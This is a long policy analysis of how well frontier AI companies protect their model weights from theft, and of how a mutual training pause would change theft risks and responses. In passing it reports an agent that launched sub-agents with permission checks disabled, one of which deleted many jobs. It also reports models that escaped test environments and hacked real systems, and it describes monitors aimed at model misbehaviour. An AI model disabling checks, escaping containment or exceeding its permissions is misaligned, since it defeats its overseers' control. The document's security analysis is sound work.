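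The end of the Soviet Union offers better evidence, because it left thousands of weapons scientists badly paid or out of work. For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists, and about 20% said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists who had received Western research grants were less willing. Saying this in a survey is very different from actually moving, and moving is different from stealing a file. Laid-off AI researchers would also be much richer than Russian physicists were in the 1990s. Still, the survey suggests that hardship makes people more willing to help a hostile state, and that paying them to do other work reduces the danger.

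Layoffs would also reduce the number of people who can reach the weights, if the company cuts off their access in time. The risky period is probably the few weeks around a departure. Ding moved the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. If a company announced layoffs in advance, hundreds of people with access might be about to leave at once.

Some employees might take the weights because they believe a powerful model should belong to everyone. Ted Hall, one of the physicists who gave Moscow the design of the plutonium bomb, later said he had been worried about an American monopoly on atomic weapons. A mutual pause could provoke a similar worry, because it would leave the best models with a few companies for years. An employee who opposed the pause might also publish the weights, hoping to make it pointless.

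But people at AI companies disagree about slowing down, and some, probably including signatories of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, would welcome a pause. Anyone who supports a pause because the models are dangerous has a strong reason not to publish them. If they suspected the company of secretly breaking the rules, they would be more likely to leak documents that proved it than the weights.

There is very little direct evidence about any of this. AI companies do not publish how many people can read their weights, or how many employees have been approached by foreign agents or dismissed for mishandling secrets. No public survey has asked AI researchers what they would do if a pause cost them their jobs, and no company has yet laid off its training staff because of one. A pause would fairly predictably make attackers willing to offer larger bribes, because the weights would be worth more.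 It is much harder to predict how employees would respond to layoffs or to the pause itself, and a few unusual people could matter more than the attitude of the rest.

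## How well are frontier weights protected now?

RAND, which catalogued the 38 routes of attack, also devised a widely used scale for rating a company's defences against them. The scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker. The last column of the table gives RAND's rough estimate of the largest operation each class would mount.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Largest operation |
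|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups, in standard operations | 100 experts, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion |

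No security level guarantees safety. RAND expects a company at SL4 to stop most standard state operations, but says only that a company at SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority ones. The attacker's budget is also a hundred times larger at SL5 than at SL4. A long mutual pause could lead a state to make stealing weights a top priority, and SL4 would then no longer be enough.

### The December 2026 ratings

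The *Financial Times* rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Faisal reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither is fully at SL3. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) also puts both below SL3. Either way, neither company could rely on its defences against a skilled state hacking group. The ratings apply to whole companies (EconoTimes, *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*, 2026), so a company might guard its most dangerous unreleased model better than its rating suggests.

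Anthropic objected that RAND did the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a good reason to doubt the exact level, since an outsider can't check who has permission to read the weights or whether the alarms work. But an outsider can miss weaknesses as easily as strengths, and Anthropic's own documents suggest a similar rating.

Anthropic calls its main package of protections ASL-3, which belongs to its own scale and is not the same as RAND's SL3. In its February 2026 risk report, it wrote that the package should stop most criminals, activists and corporate spies, but that three kinds of attacker were out of scope:

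- state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new chains of attack or recruited insiders
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks from zero-days
- "sophisticated insiders", defined as anyone who has standing access to systems that process the weights or who can request temporary access

By that definition, an engineer with routine access counts as sophisticated regardless of skill. RAND's SL3 is supposed to cover insiders, so a company that does not claim to stop its own engineers from stealing weights could well be just below SL3.

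Anthropic kept these exclusions in its next risk report, in August, and added that no frontier developer can yet stop such attackers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the document. Anthropic presumably knows much less about its competitors' security than about its own. It also expects the weights to become harder to protect, for three reasons: new computing capacity is coming online at several providers, some with weaker security than others; models are improving faster than defences; and tighter customer checks and defences against distillation make theft more attractive by comparison. A mutual pause would also make theft more attractive.

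The August report also describes a lapse at Anthropic. The company was not logging one employee's AI use, and that employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed only because of the deletion. It believes the deletion was an honest mistake, but can't confirm this because it has no monitoring records. Anthropic might not have noticed if someone had used such an agent to copy files quietly.

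In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi praises Anthropic for admitting failures like this but objects that its protections remain at ASL-3. The August report revealed that Anthropic has an unreleased model, Model 2, and Zvi thinks its theft would be extremely bad.

### What the companies have promised

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It also turned SL4 into a recommendation for the whole industry, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Anthropic did not weaken its existing protections, but it no longer commits to reaching SL4 alone. It argues that a company that holds back by itself may fall behind less careful rivals.

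Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security of roughly SL4 for models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, or that can automate research in fields such as AI. For models that can automate research, it makes an exception: developers and states bound by a credible safety regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. A mutual pause might count as such a regime, but its members are the states whose reasons to steal would grow most. The exception would be safe only if the regime could detect theft as well as illegal training, or if its members had lost interest in each other's models.

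Anthropic's planned security improvements could arrive months after the models that most need protection. In its October 2026 safety roadmap, Anthropic set a target of July 1, 2027 for completing most of a long list of security improvements. It also wrote that its models might be able to automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies capability levels that call for stronger protection. In April, Google DeepMind raised its security standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's summary of the changes. The new standard adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. It is close to SL3 but does not cover foreign intelligence agencies.

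OpenAI requires extra security controls for models that it rates "High" in biology, hacking or self-improvement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that when the company revised its rules in 2025, it had not yet said how it would respond to the next rating, "Critical". In 2026 its Astra model reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared another version of the rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

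OpenAI also monitors every use of Astra as an agent, including during training, with systems that can interrupt high-risk activity. These monitors are mainly meant to catch misbehaviour by the model, but they might also catch an intruder who, like the Hacktron researchers, had taken over an employee's agent.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares the published safety policies of 12 developers, including Meta and xAI but no Chinese company. In 2025, xAI aimed to stop a motivated non-state thief. Meta promised to let only a few experts access its most dangerous models and to guard against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish many of their weights, so those models need no protection after release. Any models that Chinese companies keep private still need protection,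 because American spies or smaller states could target them.

### Fewer copies and fewer people

RAND's first advice to companies is to keep the weights on a small number of closely watched systems. This is easy for a research model but hard for one that millions of people use. If a model the size of Kimi K3 runs on sets of eight chips, a service with 100,000 chips holds 12,500 working copies. The copies may also be spread across several companies. Anthropic sells Claude Opus 4.6 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, so the weights are presumably in data centres that other companies run.

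A company can also let fewer people read the weights and require a second employee to approve each request. The two measures work much better together. Suppose each person with access has a 1% chance of being willing to help a thief, independently of the others.

| People with access | Chance that at least one would help | Chance that at least two would |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |

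Two-person approval more than halves the risk in the larger group and cuts it to about a tenth in the smaller one. These figures overstate the risk in one way, because two corrupt employees would have to find each other and have the right permissions, though a spy agency that had recruited both could introduce them. They also understate it, because an honest colleague may approve a request without looking closely.

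Anthropic uses two-person approval and nine other main controls. Employees can run only approved software on their devices and must log in with a physical security key. Administrators with special permissions must prove their identity again every hour. Even if an intruder steals valid login details, Anthropic's systems should reject sensitive commands from an unapproved device or network. These measures would make many common attacks harder, including some that worked elsewhere. Outsiders can't judge how complete the measures are, because in the August report Anthropic blacked out its caveats to six of the ten controls.

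The companies are also hiring people who know how spies work. Constantin reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and that in August 2025 it appointed Aristedes Mahairas, an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years, as head of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic has hired from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs, which involve watching its own staff, and a former deputy director of the CIA sits on its national security advisory council.

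OpenAI has put up turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and at Meta even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the building of its Superintelligence Lab. These measures mostly protect conversations and documents, and do less to protect weights, which are in data centres far from the office.

### A design for SL5

No company has claimed to be at SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in 2025, is working out what SL5 would require, with help from security engineers at frontier companies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the task force's first draft of the standard, came out in March. Its contributors include OpenAI's head of information security, Anthropic's deputy head of information security and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA.

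The draft puts development, training and internal use on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Only machines in smaller zones of this network, called Weight Enclaves, can read the weights. Each enclave must fit within a single building. Engineers can't write or try out code interactively in an enclave, because every program must pass tests and receive a digital signature before it runs there. Experiments that don't need direct access to the weights run elsewhere on the isolated network.

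The buildings would resemble the rooms where governments handle their most secret intelligence. They would have shielding against radio signals, no wireless devices and normally no windows. Staff would enter through pairs of interlocking doors. At least two people with the highest clearance would have to be present at all times, and everyone else, including suppliers' technicians, would need an escort.

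Thiergart and colleagues intend the isolated network mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research, when most of a model's value would come from work inside the company. The public has no access to anything on the network. A company that also sold access to the same model over the internet would need copies outside the network, and a thief would presumably target those.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

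A thief who gets past every other defence still has to move a very large file. The time this takes depends on the size of the file and the speed of the connection:

*time in seconds = size in bits ÷ bits per second*

One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. The table compares a 1 TB model with Kimi K3, at 1.56 TB.

| Outbound limit | 1 TB model | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 3.5 hours |
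| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 35 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 144 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 4 years |

A thief could copy the weights out overnight at a gigabit per second, but would need three months at a megabit per second, which gives defenders more time to notice. Anthropic already limits transfers out of sensitive systems, but describes this as making theft slower and easier to detect. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce a fixed limit, which would hold even if an intruder controlled all the software and nobody noticed.

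A limit on outgoing data still has to leave room for ordinary work. Suppose researchers run 1,000 output streams at once, each at K3's top measured speed of 370 tokens a second, and a token takes about four bytes. The text alone needs about 12 megabits per second. A thief who could use all of that capacity would need about eight days to send out 1 TB. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping the model's long private reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only results. Limiting outgoing data works best for big models with few users, because it depends on the weights being far larger than the output that has to leave.

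Theft would be faster if several enclaves held the same model. If ten enclaves each held the same 1 TB model and each had a limit of one megabit per second, a thief who had broken into all ten could take a different tenth from each and finish in nine days. The thief might also compress the weights first. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of two bytes would cut the time to a quarter, but would usually reduce the model's quality. The ban on unapproved software inside the enclave is partly a defence against such compression.

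The right limit also depends on how long the weights will stay valuable. A thief who needs 93 days to copy a model normally ends up with one that is three months behind, but during a two-year pause the model would still be at the frontier when the copying finished. To make copying a 1 TB model take longer than the pause, the limit would have to be below about 127 kilobits per second.

A limit on network bandwidth doesn't stop someone from carrying weights out on a drive, which is one reason for the guards, escorts and two-person rule. It also does almost nothing to protect algorithmic secrets. A 100-page description of a training method is perhaps 300 kilobytes, which would take less than three seconds to send at one megabit per second. The draft standard covers research software as well as weights, but a company that wanted to stop the theft of ideas would need stricter building requirements.

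### Weights that run only on approved chips

Companies can encrypt weights in storage and in transit between machines. But computing with encrypted weights isn't practical at this scale, so the weights must be decrypted somewhere while the model runs. An intruder who controls the computer that houses the chip may then be able to copy them from memory.

Thiergart and colleagues propose that the weights be readable only inside the AI chip. Each chip would contain a secret key and could prove its identity and settings to other machines. The owner would send encrypted weights to chips that passed this check. The chip would decrypt them internally, block the rest of the computer from its memory, and encrypt anything it sent to another chip. Someone who copied the encrypted file could not run it on other hardware.

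Encrypting the weights so that only particular chips can decrypt them could reduce the value of a theft more than any other defence. A thief would need the owner's chips or their keys as well as the file. A key is only a few dozen bytes long, so a limit on outbound data wouldn't stop someone from copying it out. The key would have to stay locked inside the chip, and the owner would need an equally safe way to authorise new chips when old ones failed.

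Current chips are not secure enough for SL5. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely partly on the computer's main processor to isolate their memory, and commercial designs are not intended to stop an attacker who can physically open the machine. SL5 would require chips that detect tampering and perhaps erase their secrets in response. An attacker might also combine operations that are each permitted but together leak the weights. Ascend-CC, a research design, partly addresses this by having the chip check the sequence of tasks as well as each task.

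### What SL5 would cost, and when it could be ready

The largest drawback is probably slower research. Staff could no longer run quick experiments on the weights or use the ordinary internet on the same network, and they would have much less freedom to choose where they work. The one-building rule could also stop a company from joining several data centres for one training run. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that enclaves might exchange updates once a day on encrypted drives, but call the idea speculative.

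In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototype isolated environments to measure how much productivity its researchers would lose by working in them, and it planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future. It gave no figure for the lost productivity and had not focused on matching physical security.

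The Task Force hopes to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. It wants companies to prepare early enough that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The first draft therefore concentrates on the slowest work, such as constructing buildings and ordering hardware. New chip features take years to develop, so AI companies have to approach chipmakers while a chip is still being designed.

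Some problems may remain even with enough money and time. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet staff well enough without the government's help, or whether any encryption equipment can secure long-distance links against the strongest states. They also want companies to screen all incoming data for hidden attacks on the models, but no known method does this reliably against a skilled attacker. Their draft does not yet include defences against a model that tries to steal its own weights.

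### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act doesn't define "adequate" by RAND's levels. An accompanying voluntary code of practice asks companies to name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary of how it meets the code.

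OpenAI uses the same document to comply with California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers, and to follow what they publish. It sets no minimum level of security, so a company can comply even if it says it aims only to stop criminals. Companies must report certain serious incidents to California, but the theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. The law therefore would not force a company to report the most likely kind of theft by a government, secret copying that injures nobody at first.

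In January 2025, the Biden administration announced export controls on the most capable closed weights, with security conditions for storing them abroad. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply. According to Faisal, former US deputy national security adviser Anne Neuberger argues that AI companies' spending on security doesn't match their own warnings about the risks, and that the government should require them to do more.

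## Does a pause make the weights easier or harder to protect?

Faisal places OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, so they would begin a pause without defences that could reliably stop a state's best hackers. A pause would give the companies time to build better defences, but also give the hackers more time to get in.

### What a company can do with the time

Anthropic is already trying this on a small scale. It has delayed pretraining its next model, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, as saying that the company mainly wanted to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). *Anthropic CEO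 reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Amodei would extend it if necessary. Anthropic is also moving technical staff into safeguards work while other research continues, according to *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Six weeks is long enough to remove unnecessary permissions and close gaps in logging, but not to build a shielded building or design a new chip. Anthropic's list of planned security improvements runs until July 2027. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks refining them anyway. Outsiders can't rule that out, and it is too early to tell whether security has improved.

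OpenAI made a similar choice in August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Engineers isolated risky programs from the internet, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and cut back permanent access rights. They were mainly trying to contain OpenAI's own models after the Hugging Face attack, but an intruder would also find fewer access rights to steal. Eleven days earlier, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had announced stronger protection and encryption for weights. OpenAI had also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements.

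Security also uses computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used for the inference it covers. That would burden a company racing to train its next model, but a paused company might have idle chips to run the monitoring.

A long pause could also reduce the number of people who need access. During training, engineers repeatedly save, test and move copies of the weights. Much of this stops when training stops, so the company can remove access that people no longer need, though layoffs could create insiders with a grievance. The largest security benefit of a long pause may be that the isolated networks in the draft SL5 standard would be less disruptive to adopt, because their main drawback is slower research and a pause would already have stopped much of that research.

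Competition normally discourages this security work. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows the companies' safety plans, expects them to abandon their current security plans because strong security is costly. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a forum post, estimates that reaching SL5 could take up to five years of research and development, with massive investment. If a pause bound every leading developer, none of them would fall behind by doing this work. A company acting alone could. Amodei calls even six weeks "very substantial", since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

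Finally, a pause stops the models that need protecting from becoming more dangerous. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that authorities can keep powerful models from spreading by preventing their training. Barnett argues that this takes far fewer resources than containing a dangerous model afterwards, which would mean monitoring even small computing clusters. Defenders could also spend three years securing today's best model without having to protect a much more powerful one by the end.

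### Is poor security a reason to slow down?

Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, argues that American companies should not advance the frontier until they can keep out state hackers. If China can steal the result, the United States pays for the research and loses the lead over China that the companies often say they must keep. It also loses the chance to use that lead to proceed carefully. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* made much the same case in 2024, arguing that trillions of dollars of investment would not matter if China could steal the weights or the key algorithmic secrets.

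Whether a delay to improve security is worthwhile depends on how likely theft is and how much the delay reduces that likelihood. Suppose an American company is seven months ahead of China and delays for six weeks, or 1.4 months, while China keeps working. The lead falls to 5.6 months, which is 80% of what it was. If a theft would wipe out the lead and nothing else matters, the delay can increase the company's expected lead only if the chance of theft was above 20% to begin with. If the chance was 50%, the company would have to reduce it to below 37.5%. Six weeks of security work might achieve that against a criminal gang, but probably not against a leading state.

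A longer delay could improve security much more, but the company would also lose more of its lead. After seven months, China would have caught up without stealing anything. This is a weakness in Harjas's case for the United States slowing down alone, but it largely disappears if China slows down too. The calculation also leaves out the harm a thief could do with the model, which might justify a delay even if the company lost its whole lead.

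Better security might encourage racing. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, another forum post, argues that winning a race is worth less if the loser can copy the winner's model. Good security prevents that copying, so both sides may try harder to win. The post calls this one plausible effect and doesn't claim that better security is harmful overall. Jordan, in *Peter Jordan's quick takes*, raises a similar doubt by imagining a world in which anyone can easily steal any model.

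During a mutual pause, there is less of a race to encourage. The effect would matter more in the months before the pause, when each side might rush to finish one last model that it expected to keep to itself for years.

### What the attackers gain

An attacker normally has to hurry because a model goes out of date. During a long pause, a spy agency could place someone in a junior job and wait for them to be promoted, or break into a supplier and wait for the AI company to install the supplier's equipment. It could also map the company's network slowly enough to avoid setting off alarms. The company would have to keep its defences working throughout the pause, because a single missed update could give the attacker a way in.

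The owner could delete a model that it considered too dangerous to keep. But rivals would have no proof that every copy was gone, so they might keep trying to steal it.

Security budgets could shrink or grow. If one company paused alone, customers would leave for newer models, and it would have less money for guards and engineers. In a mutual pause, it could put some of the money saved on training into security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that closing security gaps would take substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings. After several quiet years, a company might start to see this spending as easy to cut, especially if nobody had noticed a theft.

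Inspectors create a harder problem, because they learn how a site's security works when they check it. Barnett suggests that if states did not trust the devices that monitor chips, they could give each other full visibility into what the chips were running. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping a model's weights in a few physical locations, with security that another party can verify. An inspector from a rival state might learn a lot about the doors, cameras and staff routines at these sites without ever touching the weights.

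Anthropic has already given outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). This access does not necessarily let them read the weights, and most checks on a pause would not require reading them. An inspector can count chips or measure power use without seeing what is in the chips' memory.

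If inspectors did need to read the weights, the risk of theft would rise quickly. If each of 20 employees has a 1% chance of being willing to help a thief, adding ten equally trustworthy inspectors raises the chance that at least one person would help from 18% to 26%. The increase would be larger if any inspector worked for the state that wants the weights, because that inspector's chance of helping would be far higher than 1%.

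### How the risk adds up over time

The length of a pause matters even if the defences never get worse. In an online discussion of RAND's scale, one participant took SL5 to mean that a top-priority Chinese effort would have a 10 to 20% chance of stealing the weights within two years. Another, who had worked in formal security, doubted that anyone could protect a file in use that well. The discussion below uses the first participant's figures as an illustration, not a forecast.

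If the chance of theft in each two-year period is *p*, and stays the same, then over *n* periods:

*chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

Over six years, *n* is 3, so the chance is 27% if *p* is 10% and 49% if *p* is 20%. The chance is the same over two years if three equally protected companies each face an independent attack, because a state then has three chances to steal a frontier model.

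| Situation | If *p* = 10% | If *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| One company, two years | 10% | 20% |
| One company, six years | 27% | 49% |
| Three companies, two years | 27% | 49% |
| Three companies, six years | 61% | 87% |
| One company, six years, risk halves every two years | 17% | 32% |
| One company, six years, twice as many attempts | 47% | 74% |
| One company, six years, both of these changes | 31% | 53% |

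The last row is close to the plain six-year figure. Defenders who halved the risk every two years would do little more than offset a doubling of attempts, which a mutual pause could plausibly cause by making the weights more valuable.

The calculation for three companies assumes that their defences fail independently. If all three relied on the same cloud provider or the same chips, one flaw might expose them all, and their combined risk would be closer to that of a single company. A state with only enough experts for one top-priority operation would also have to choose a target or divide its effort.

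A constant rate may overstate the risk over long periods. Suppose the defences are equally likely to be perfect or twice as weak as the average. The two-year risk is still 10 or 20%, but the six-year risk is only 24 or 39%, because there is a 50% chance that no attempt will ever succeed. But defences that nobody has properly tested could be far worse than SL5 is supposed to be.

### Is AI helping attackers or defenders more?

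During 2026, AI has probably helped attackers more than defenders in general, but the companies that make it may be an exception.

In March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic was privately warning officials that its unreleased Mythos model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. NDTV's *OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch AI models that can hack* quotes an unpublished Anthropic blog post predicting models that could exploit flaws in ways that "far outpace the efforts of defenders". Both forecasts came from a company that sells AI to defenders. But *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* (Sabin, 2026) reports that by August somebody had attacked American water systems with what appeared to be an AI-generated script. Hackers used to spend a long time learning how such systems worked, and AI has drastically reduced that effort.

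OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking, which Astra reached in 2026, covers models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Johnson also reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies got out of internal test environments over the summer, and that some of them hacked into real systems. Unlike most thieves, these models started inside the companies' networks, but an intruder who had taken over an employee's account would face some of the same internal barriers.

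AI has helped defenders too. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes how AI can find flaws, automate repairs and speed up the response to an attack. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), Anthropic started Project Glasswing to try to prevent a cybersecurity crisis after Mythos showed hacking ability at the level of a nation-state. Firefox's developers fixed bugs with Mythos, which shows what defenders can achieve if they get a strong model early.

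An AI company is in a better position than a water utility to use this help because it has the strongest models before anyone else and can fix much of its own software within hours. OpenAI is already setting its models to attack its internal defences continuously. When its monitoring system flags suspicious activity by an AI agent, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false or pause the work. Copying a terabyte at a gigabit per second takes more than two hours, so a similar alarm on outgoing data could interrupt a theft before the copy is complete. These measures do little to stop a bribed technician from copying the weights onto a portable drive.

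Who gains from AI during a pause depends on who has stopped training. In a mutual pause, defenders at the leading companies would keep better models than their attackers had throughout the pause. They could also search the same software for flaws repeatedly, and each fix would be permanent. Attackers could still find better ways to use old models, but they would have no new ones.

If the United States and its allies paused alone, then once China's models overtook theirs, American companies would be defending themselves with weaker AI than their attackers had. A company that paused by itself could still buy newer models from its competitors to help protect its own.

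### Security before the pause, or during it?

The illustration assumed SL5 from the first day, but no company has SL5. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* cites RAND's judgement that security against the most capable states could take many years to achieve, and so recommends starting the work early. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, a leader of the SL5 Task Force said the group aimed to give American companies the option of SL5 within three years, which roughly matches its current target of 2028 or 2029.

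Suppose a six-year pause began with today's security, and a top-priority effort to steal the weights had a 60% chance of success in the first two years (an invented figure). If the companies then reached SL5, and the chance fell to 10 to 20% in each later two-year period, the risk of theft over the six years would be 68 to 74%. If SL5 were in place from the start, the risk would be 27 to 49%.

An early theft also gives the thief more time to use the model, and security that arrives two years into a pause would do nothing about a copy already stolen. Assuming the 10% figure for SL5 and a constant rate of theft within each period, a thief would have the model for an average of 39 of the 72 months if security came late, but only 10 if it came first. These averages count cases with no theft as zero months.

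Companies would have to do some of the work of protecting weights before a training ban. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests models that can run only on specific hardware and models that resist retraining for dangerous purposes. If developers have to build in these features during training, they may not be able to add them to existing models under a strict compute cap.

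But waiting for SL5 before pausing could mean two or three more years of training, which would produce models that are much more dangerous to lose. A model stolen during those years would soon be out of date, which would limit the lasting damage. If the models were already good enough to speed up AI research, though, the thief might not fall behind. In that case, pausing now with imperfect security would be safer than training better models until SL5 is ready.

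Governments could partly avoid this choice by making further training depend on security. Johnson reports that Amodei sees two ways to slow AI down: limiting the computing power for AI research, or blocking new models until their developers have matching safeguards. He prefers the second because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. Under a pause with a fixed end date, guards and isolated networks are only an expense, but managers would have more reason to pay for them if the company needed them to get permission to train again. The company might then want the cheapest security that meets the requirement, so independent testers would have to check it by trying to break in.

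The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companies could make certain improvements relatively quickly if they coordinated. They could cut the number of copies of the weights and the number of people with access to them while governments were still negotiating an agreement, when the incentive to steal is probably strongest.

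## What would one successful theft do to the pause?

Even good defences may fail once in a pause that lasts for years, so governments need some idea of how they would respond to a theft. The damage would depend on who had the stolen copy, whether the owner knew about the theft, and most of all on what the model could do.

### If a member of the pause takes the weights

Suppose the United States and China have both paused, and China steals a copy of an American company's best model without anyone noticing. China closes a gap of about seven months and is now level with the United States. Inspectors find no illegal training because there is none. China now has more reason to support the pause, since it keeps anyone from building a better model than the one China stole. For a while, a secret theft might even make the agreement more stable.

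The harm would come later, because American officials would still be planning around a seven-month lead that no longer existed. They might agree to end the pause on the assumption that they could restart slowly and carefully, then discover that China had caught up. If the stolen model was good at AI research, China could also use the pause to look for better training methods and end up ahead.

If the company does notice, its managers may hesitate to tell anyone, because the news could frighten customers and investors. If they do tell the government, it could accuse China publicly. That would put pressure on China, but it might reveal how American investigators traced the theft, and China would probably deny everything. A private complaint would leave room for a deal, such as one that opened more of China's small computing sites to inspectors. China would want to keep both the copy and the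 agreement. The United States would still have its own model, and China still could not legally train a better one, so both governments would have some reason to stay in the agreement.

### If a state outside the pause takes them

A theft does more harm to a one-sided pause. If only the United States and its allies stop training, they have six or seven months before China catches up on its own. A theft lets China catch up immediately. If the pausing countries don't notice the theft, they will keep pausing while China trains the stolen model further and moves ahead. If they do notice, they will probably want to resume training, because each month of waiting puts them further behind.

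*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, illustrates this pressure. In the story, China steals the best model of OpenBrain, a fictional American company, in February 2027. A monitoring system detects the transfer, and OpenBrain's leaders tell the White House, which sends military and intelligence staff to tighten security. The president also orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, the Chinese developer that received the model. The attacks do little damage because China has moved much of its computing power to a site with no outside connections. Both countries reposition forces around Taiwan.

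In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain's safety team suspects by September that a newer model is working against the company and wants to stop using it. Others at the company object that DeepCent is only two months behind and that a pause could hand China the lead. *AI 2027* says in its summary that the theft worsens competitive pressure by shortening the American lead. But DeepCent does not overtake OpenBrain. Even with the stolen model, it moves at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips.

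The scenario's events are invented, so they aren't evidence that any of this will happen, and no pause is in force when the theft takes place. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a later story, also has China steal a model, but it borrows the scenario's setting and fictional companies, so it doesn't add independent support.

If the thief is instead a small holdout and nearly every other country has paused, it can run and retrain the model without any legal limit, though only as far as its chips allow. If the members discover the theft, the United States and China have a common reason to act against the thief because it has left them both worse off, and this might bring them closer together. But the theft could also lead members to leave the pause. In a defence of its draft treaty, MIRI concedes that those with their own hardware may do so and join the race if they are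 not confident they can stop an illegal project.

### If somebody publishes them

Everyone soon learns about a public leak. China catches up with the United States, as it would if it had stolen the weights itself, but so does any other country with enough chips. States no longer have a reason to steal that model, and no single rival gains an advantage over the others. The owner loses much of its income from selling access, because other companies can offer the same model for little more than the cost of running it.

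The new danger is that more people could use the model. A government that has stolen a model will usually try to keep it away from terrorists and criminals, whereas a leak makes it available to them for free. A private sale falls in between. Each buyer may think it is the only one, and none will tell the owner. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop weights from spreading beyond a limited group, but that it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody in the group had made further copies.

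### Why a compute cap can't contain a dangerous model

Barnett worries most about a stolen or published model that is "catastrophically dangerous", meaning that it can cause catastrophic harm directly, can substantially help someone build one that could cause such harm, or could be modified to do either.

Under a compute cap, inspectors track new chips from the few factories that make them and check what the largest clusters are doing. They can ignore small clusters, because nobody can train a frontier model on one in a reasonable time.

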